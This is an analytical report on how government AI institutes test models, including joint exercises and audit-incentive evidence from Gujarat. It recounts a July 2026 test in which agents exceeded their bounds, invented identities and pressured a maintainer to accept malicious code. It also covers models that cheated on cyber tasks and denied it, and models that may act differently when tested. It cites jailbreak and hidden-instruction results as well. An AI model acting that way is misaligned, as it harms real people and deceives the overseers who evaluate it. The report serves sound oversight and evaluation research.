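Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare the two results directly. Together, the two versions succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent, testers would need roughly 40 attempts with each version.

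The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is further evidence that it was better. The average number of steps completed helps too, because it includes progress made in attempts that fell short. A few attempts are enough when the difference is very large. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give an interval of about 76 to 100 percent, so luck can't easily explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and a model that failed every time.

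More attempts would not necessarily cost much, since 40 would come to about $6,700 at the typical price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Testers are probably shorter on time with the model and on staff to check the transcripts than on money.

### The July 2026 runs on the live internet

UK AISI's most troubling result came from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the models open internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

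In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

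Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The confidence intervals used for The Last Ones would therefore not apply.

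The test's design also contributed to agents going outside the intended rules. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task could not be solved within those rules. Nobody had told the agents to limit their use of the internet or to avoid deceiving people. But some agents went outside the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Outside experts disagreed about how to interpret the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thought talk of AI going rogue could hide the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, took the models' behavior more seriously because similar behavior had appeared at several developers, all of which had strong financial reasons to prevent it. He called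 the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought the institute should have monitored it from the start.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." UK AISI had relied on general security monitoring, which flagged unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff then stopped all runs within an hour. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

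UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it could resume most of its work, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The episode reflects poorly on the institute's judgment, but the institute was open about it. It published the details itself, including its own mistakes, and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

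### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models, as President Trump's AI Action Plan instructed. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The widest capability gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

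The differences in safeguards were larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates".

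In May 2026, CAISI estimated that a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the best American models. The gap was about two months according to DeepSeek's own results. CAISI also explained its method in more detail in this evaluation.

CAISI's estimate uses a version of item response theory, which psychologists developed to score human exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

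pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then puts ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76 percent chance and GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance. The eight-month figure is the approximate time between the release of GPT-5, an American model of similar ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro itself.

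One criticism of the statistics is that data from AI benchmarks often differ from data from human exams (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*). An exam may have thousands of students, while CAISI's chart covered 35 models. A single ability score also hides the difference between a model that is average at everything and one that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking.

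A different but reasonable set of tests could also have produced a much smaller gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5. On the other three, it was 33 to 39 points behind. CAISI built two of those three. One of the two is not public, and on the other CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from only some of the tasks.

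CAISI addressed such doubts in the evaluation itself. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which suggests it ran the model properly. It defended its statistical model as simple and good at predicting results. These are sensible precautions against bias, but they don't show which mix of tests best represents a model's overall ability.

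CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese developers. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's scores by 5 to 10 percent.

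The GLM-5.2 results also suggest a smaller gap between the two countries. CAISI judged the model equal in overall ability to an American model released six months earlier, and equal in hacking ability to one released four months earlier. UK AISI had separately estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The two offices' estimates are close, though they didn't measure exactly the same thing.

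The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might add to its service, and warned that tests of that service could give different results. This is a fair test of what someone can do with a downloaded model, but not of how the companies protect ordinary customers. For the capability tests, CAISI turned the American filters off, so those scores are for versions the public cannot use.

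CAISI worked with UK AISI again on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 also scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. It did not reach the most serious level of attack in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models reached it in 20 on average.

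GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in this assessment but 21 percent in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Differences in how the offices ran the test may explain the gap. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that published margins of error can leave out part of the uncertainty.

### Whether system cards show that CAISI finds less

Transformer pointed out that recent system cards credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities but do not credit CAISI with finding any. This does not show that CAISI found none, because developers write the cards and decide what to include. OpenAI's card for o1, for example, left out both governments' results.

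CAISI has also had more access to recent American models than the cards might suggest. Its GLM-5.2 report includes results for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards turned off. Some of its findings may be classified. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, although the GLM-5.2 report came out in July. The kind of work also matters, because looking for jailbreaks produces a list of flaws that a developer can fix and acknowledge, rather than the score that comes from measuring how well a model can hack.

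Secrecy probably doesn't explain everything, because UK AISI also handles sensitive findings and developers still mention them. The cards are therefore some evidence that UK AISI finds more flaws, as one would expect from its larger staff, but weak evidence that CAISI can't find them. Outsiders could compare the two offices much more fairly if each published a yearly count of the flaws it had reported to developers, without details.

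### Limits that any tester faces

More staff and money would not remove some of the problems in these evaluations, including lack of time. The two offices published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores came from a wider range of tasks. Long tests make short deadlines harder to meet. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost 43 hours to solve Zero Energy, so twelve attempts one after another would take about three weeks. Testers can run attempts side by side, but they still have to check each one.

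Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. A model might hide an ability or follow rules it would otherwise break. It might also behave more recklessly because it treats the people it meets as fictional. UK AISI could not tell how far this explained the July incident. It found mixed evidence on whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Cheating can inflate a model's score, and testers cannot detect it just by asking the model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI caught five frontier models cheating on cyber tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

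Tests also become too easy. UK AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

The test had too few hard tasks to measure how much better Mythos Preview was. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate the measure. The limit lets the institute compare models over time, but the results understate what the models can do.

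CAISI's three mathematics tests also barely distinguish between the strongest models. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three leading American models all scored at least 95 percent on them. The tests still count towards a model's overall score.

Even a good test may not change what a developer does, since neither office can force changes. Open-weight models leave even less chance to act on a test's results, because a developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27, four days after the joint assessment appeared.

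### NIST's evaluation platform and its unpublished data

NIST has started to address the risk that models have already been trained on the test questions. On July 24, 2026, it published the plan for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for testing models on data that their developers cannot see. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not CAISI, runs the platform.

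According to NIST (2026), some participants provide a dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it, while other participants provide models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data, scores them all in the same way and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary.

The data stay hidden so that models cannot learn the answers in training, which is also why UK AISI has private hacking challenges. Keeping the data private also lets NIST use material that its owners don't want to make public. NIST wants the platform to eventually handle sensitive but unclassified government data.

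CAISI's software tests show why unpublished test data might matter. In CAISI's evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent on a well-known public benchmark. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished benchmark, they scored 42 and 60 percent, widening the gap from 4 points to 18. The gap may have grown because GLM-5.2 benefited from seeing public test material during training, or because PortBench tests a different skill, moving programs from one programming language to another. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

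AITE is still too small to help much with the risks that UK AISI and CAISI study. It started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. None of them measures a dangerous ability. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but for now it warns against assuming that a model's results will carry over to other tasks.

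Hiding a test also makes its mistakes harder to find. Researchers can check a public benchmark by reading its questions, but they cannot do that with AITE's data, so they have to rely on NIST and the organizations that supply the data to get the questions right.

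## What happened when several countries ran the same tests

Other governments can check a testing body's results by running the same test and comparing the results. The International Network tried this in three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, each meant to compare methods rather than rate the models. For much of the work, one office ran the model and the others graded its answers, so fewer tests were truly repeated than the term "joint testing" suggests.

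| Exercise | Offices that ran models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in 10 languages, two sets of hacking tasks |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore, Britain, Australia, the EU, France, South Korea | Two unnamed models as agents, two unnamed open models for hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, two sets of hacking tasks |

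### The pilot and how one score rose by six points

In October and November 2024, CAISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, with advice from other members. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they chose three public benchmarks even though they knew two were probably too easy.

The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school math word problems. All three offices showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Even so, the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent (plus or minus 0.5 points) in CAISI's, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

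The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was the parser, the program that picks the final answer out of the model's text. A parser written for one answer format can mark a correct answer wrong if the model uses another. The other cause was the limit on output length, which can cut a model off before it reaches its answer. With both settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

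More than 60 percent of the wrong answers in Singapore's first run came from the test setup. A foreign government given only the 89.9 percent figure could not have known this. Asking Singapore to repeat the run would not have helped much, since a faulty parser makes the same kind of mistake every time. The government would have needed the code and the transcripts. In a test of hacking or biology, the same fault would make a model look less dangerous than it is.

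Aligning the settings did not remove every difference. UK AISI's final score was 94.8 percent, 1.6 points below CAISI's. If the three governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above 95 percent, the other two results would have triggered action but the British one would not.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The offices deliberately prompted the model in different ways. CAISI had it reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 percent in CAISI's test, 77.5 percent in Singapore's and 73.3 percent in UK AISI's.

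These are F1 scores, which combine precision (P), the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "1066" and the model writes "It happened in 1066", recall is 1 but precision is 1/4, so F1 is 0.4. Telling the model to answer briefly can therefore raise its score without improving its reading comprehension.

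All three scores are valid. A heavily refined prompt better shows what a determined user could get from the model, while a basic one is closer to ordinary use. The offices found it more informative to report the spread of scores across prompting methods than a single figure.

CAISI ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, alone. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. All of CAISI's worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

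### Harmful requests in ten languages

The main part of the second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on the prompts, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. People who knew the language then judged the responses too, and their verdicts decided the scores.

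Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that, on average, 85.1 percent of one model's responses and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. They did not reveal which model was which. Results were mostly slightly worse in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points.

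The AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15 percent). It arose most often when the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the warning as enough.

Some of the judge's errors were obvious. In one French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge still recorded the secret as safe. In Farsi, the judge often missed refusals unless they came at the start of a response, although Farsi speakers tend to explain first and refuse later. It also flagged a story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but not the English version about a man called Caleb.

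Human grading also depends on the country where it is done. Canada's reviewers graded the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, which made some of the tests invalid. One prompt was meant to get the model to help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's work, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The models also rarely replied fully in Cantonese, and one answered half the prompts in English.

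These problems limit what a government can learn from another country's safeguard scores. A model's score on a British test in English is weak evidence of how it behaves with users in Nairobi, and even a Swahili score is doubtful until Swahili speakers have checked the grading. The exercise's figures are only indicative, since they come from one run per language and most languages had few reviewers.

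UK AISI led a separate part on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on a benchmark that France had developed, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for this part. It reports that comparing the results took less time than in the pilot because everyone had agreed on the prompts beforehand and used UK AISI's Inspect software.

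### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third and largest exercise tested models working as agents, with tools such as email and file search. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless requests with malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page the agent had to read, and some were vague requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely.

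One agent passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, noted that even the best results were lower than those in the weakest category of the previous exercise, though the models and tasks had changed. They thought the drop might mean agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

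The overall pass rate mixes safety with competence. An agent passes a malicious task by refusing it, but it can fail a harmless one by using a tool badly. Agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English for that kind of reason. The French team concluded that an overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that testers should report each type of task separately.

Canada's analysis of the Farsi results found that when attackers hid instructions in the material, both agents scored better on safety in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable, so a good score today could fail to predict how safe the next model will be.

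The sample was also small. The stronger agent passed 57.1 percent of tasks in English and 47.4 percent in Farsi, or about 89 tasks against 74. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.571 × 0.429/156 + 0.474 × 0.526/156) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. The gap of 9.7 points is less than twice that, so it suggests a real difference without establishing one. The national teams didn't even agree on the English figure. The Canadian chapter gives the stronger agent's score as 57.1 percent and the French chapter gives it as 60.

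Two AI judges graded the agents this time, and both did worse than the single judge had done with chat responses. They disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and were usually more lenient than people. Human reviewers also found some questions difficult, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor.

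In the hacking part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran the same tests on two open models, Model E and Model F, to make sure their setups matched. Each then changed particular settings to see how much the scores moved. With the standard prompt, Model E solved on average 10.5 percent of Cybench and 67.5 percent of Intercode, an easier benchmark. Model F solved 8.2 percent and 56.5 percent. Scores therefore differed far more between benchmarks than between models.

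Most of the other changes had little effect, except for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 percent, while Model F's changed much less. The team thought this might be because Model F's other settings already excluded unlikely words. The report's closing recommendations mistakenly swap the two models and name Model F as the sensitive one.

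Doubling the token limit for each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues cautioned that this probably applies only to models of the strength tested.

Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores further. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A country that accepted the scores without reading the transcripts would have attributed these failures to the models.

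### Who took part

The American role shrank with each exercise. CAISI helped lead the pilot and ran all three of its benchmarks. The United States had a small part in the second exercise, the multilingual tests. The full report does not list it among the nine participants, but the Network's shorter summary credits the Americans with input and analysis on hacking. The United States had no part in the third exercise, although the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. The full report on that exercise lists Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives the same list.

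Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published reports and recorded what each member did.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
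| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation to the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading rules. Adan and colleagues argue that contributing in this way does not give a country the means to evaluate models independently. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. Wealth alone doesn't explain which countries ran the tests, since Canada, a rich country, has no recorded runs either.

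The pilot report names only its three leaders, and reports may omit some of what other members did. The documents also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Australia's example suggests that a member can run tests before it has much of an institute. Australia drew on universities, companies and its national science agency to take part in both later exercises before it announced its own institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

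For trust between countries, the lack of repeated runs matters more than who took part. When Singapore runs a model and eight other offices grade the output, those offices can catch bad grading and bad translation. They are much less likely to catch a fault in how Singapore ran the model, which is the kind of fault found in the pilot.

Adan and colleagues looked for later exercises up to October 2026 and found none. Britain and the United States jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, but no other members took part.

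### What members agreed in San Diego and Seoul

The Network turned from joint tests to written guidance. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and the Network published eight areas of consensus the following February. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that testers should:

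- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match prompts and settings to the purpose, whether that is finding a model's best performance or its ordinary performance
- check quality, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists
- include estimates of uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic
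- consider different languages and cultures

Several of these points match problems from the joint exercises. Reading transcripts exposed the parser fault in the pilot, and stating the purpose would have explained why three competent teams had such different scores on SQuAD2.0. But the list doesn't specify what result would make a model too dangerous to release, or commit any member to accept another's findings.

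Members had not settled whether every test needs a "risk model" (an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm) or what testers should do first when money and time are short. They also disagreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, and they didn't know how best to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, rather than just the model inside it.

The remaining question, how much information to share, affects trust between countries most. The pilot teams could find the cause of their disagreement because they could share everything about a public benchmark and an open model. Testers can't share a weapons test as freely, because its questions could help an attacker. Governments therefore find it hardest to check one another's work on the most serious risks.

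The Network completed its first best-practice document around its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document builds on NIST's guidance for automated benchmark tests. Its advice for outside evaluators covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, bringing out what a model can do, keeping logs and fixing bugs. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes papers that three members published on the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as weapons-related datasets and successful jailbreaks. France's recommended starting with light tests and asking what decision the results would change. Singapore's wrote about whole systems. The Network plans to work next on guidance for testing agents.

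### Whether the new name was a retreat from safety

The Network dropped "Safety" from its name at the San Diego meeting, and there are two ways to read the change.

One interpretation is that members gave up on safety as a shared goal. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the Network as the start of "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, an account from a civil society project, says the Network's mandate later changed along with its name. The American description of the Network has also become more nationalistic. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the aims of taking part are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian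 influence". Most importantly, the joint exercises, which had tested fraud, jailbreaks and hacking, stopped. The guidance that followed is about how to run a good test of almost anything.

The other reading is that the Network narrowed its work to what all ten members could support. Its joint work had been about measurement from the beginning. The 2024 pilot report said the aim was to explore methods rather than produce new safety findings, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third exercise in similar terms. The new focus also brought the Americans back. CAISI, which had missed the third exercise, hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST presented the "preliminary consensus" as reflecting CAISI's own efforts. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes kept "Safety" in their names and continued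 to contribute.

The second reading fits the record better. The Network had never set safety limits or judged whether a model was fit for release, so it had no such role to give up. Better guidance should prevent some of the errors that the exercises uncovered. Narrowing still had a drawback, because only another joint test can show whether ten offices that follow the same guidance now get the same answer. The case for a retreat will look weak if the planned work on agents leads to a fourth exercise that covers dangerous abilities, and much stronger if the Network produces only documents.

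## Experiments on inspectors who depend on those they inspect

Joint tests are good at exposing honest mistakes, such as the faulty parser in the International Network's pilot, but they help less when a tester has a reason to report a good result. The best causal evidence on how such incentives affect inspectors comes from other industries, especially from a randomized trial with pollution auditors in India.

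### Why a false pass can pay

In an invented example, an inspector earns 100 a year from a client that breaks the rules. If the inspector reports this, there is a 50 percent chance that the client will hire someone else and the inspector will lose five years of fees. Honesty therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 × 5 × 100 = 250. If the inspector passes the client anyway, the authorities have a 5 percent chance of catching the lie and imposing a fine of 1,000. Lying has an expected cost of only 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the inspector is financially better off lying.

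Now suppose a central body assigns inspectors to clients and re-checks 20 percent of their reports, catching every false pass among those it re-checks. The client can't dismiss the inspector, so an inspector loses nothing by reporting honestly but loses an average of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 by giving a false pass.

In general, honesty pays when

qF > pL

where p is the chance of losing the client after a failing report, L is the income lost with the client, q is the chance that someone catches a false pass, and F is the fine.

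| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of lying | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses inspector, 5% of lies caught | 250 | 50 | Lying, by 200 |
| Client chooses inspector, 20% caught | 250 | 200 | Lying, by 50 |
| Central assignment, 5% caught | 0 | 50 | Honesty, by 50 |
| Central assignment, 20% caught | 0 | 200 | Honesty, by 200 |

Here, re-checking alone works only if it catches more than 25 percent of lies. Central assignment alone makes honesty more profitable than lying, but a client could undo that with a bribe of just over 50. With both reforms, the bribe would have to exceed 200.

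### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system had safeguards on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

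Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for this kind of audit. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for comparison. The trial covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

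- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor. The typical re-check came ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

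Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent teams' measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The re-checks found that 59 percent did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

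| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The reforms therefore cut false passes by about 80 percent. They didn't end false reporting, since far too many particulate readings still fell just under the limit.

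The result doesn't seem to be due to better auditors joining the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, readings reported for plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than those for plants in the other system. A similar comparison using the re-checks was less precise because it had far fewer readings, but its result was in the same direction.

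Pollution also fell at plants in the new system. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.40, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

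*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network that several of the researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28 percent across air and water pollutants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated effect on air pollution was small and could be due to chance.

The dirtiest plants made almost all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. It did so in less than 10 percent of cases where the reading was under one and a half times the limit, so an accurate report carried little risk for a plant slightly over the limit.

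### Which of the four changes mattered

The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues thought some of the changes would fail on their own. For example, an auditor who was paid more but not re-checked could pocket the extra money or pass it back to the client. In the invented example, too, re-checking 20 percent of reports is not enough while clients still choose their inspectors.

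Two of the changes, the accuracy bonus and the re-checks, each seem to have had an effect of their own. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently been re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system but not at plants under the new one, perhaps because they realized that re-checks could happen under the old system. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main results.

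Two years may also be too short to show how people adapt. Duflo and colleagues acknowledged that the re-checkers could eventually start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software to choose the auditor instead of the plant or the regulator. India followed in August 2025 with national audit rules that include random assignment and bar auditors from projects in which they have financial, family or professional ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argued that the national system also needs pooled fees and re-audits, which were central to the trial.

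### Evidence from carbon credits and bond ratings

Similar problems appear in the market for carbon credits, where companies pay for emission cuts made elsewhere and project developers hire the auditors. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles studied 95 projects that earlier researchers had accused of overstating their benefits. They found that 64 percent of the auditors still active in the largest credit registry had approved at least one of these projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). This suggests that the failures involved more than a few bad firms. The figure doesn't show how often auditors fail, because the study chose projects already facing such accusations, and a busy auditor could approve one bad project among hundreds of good ones.

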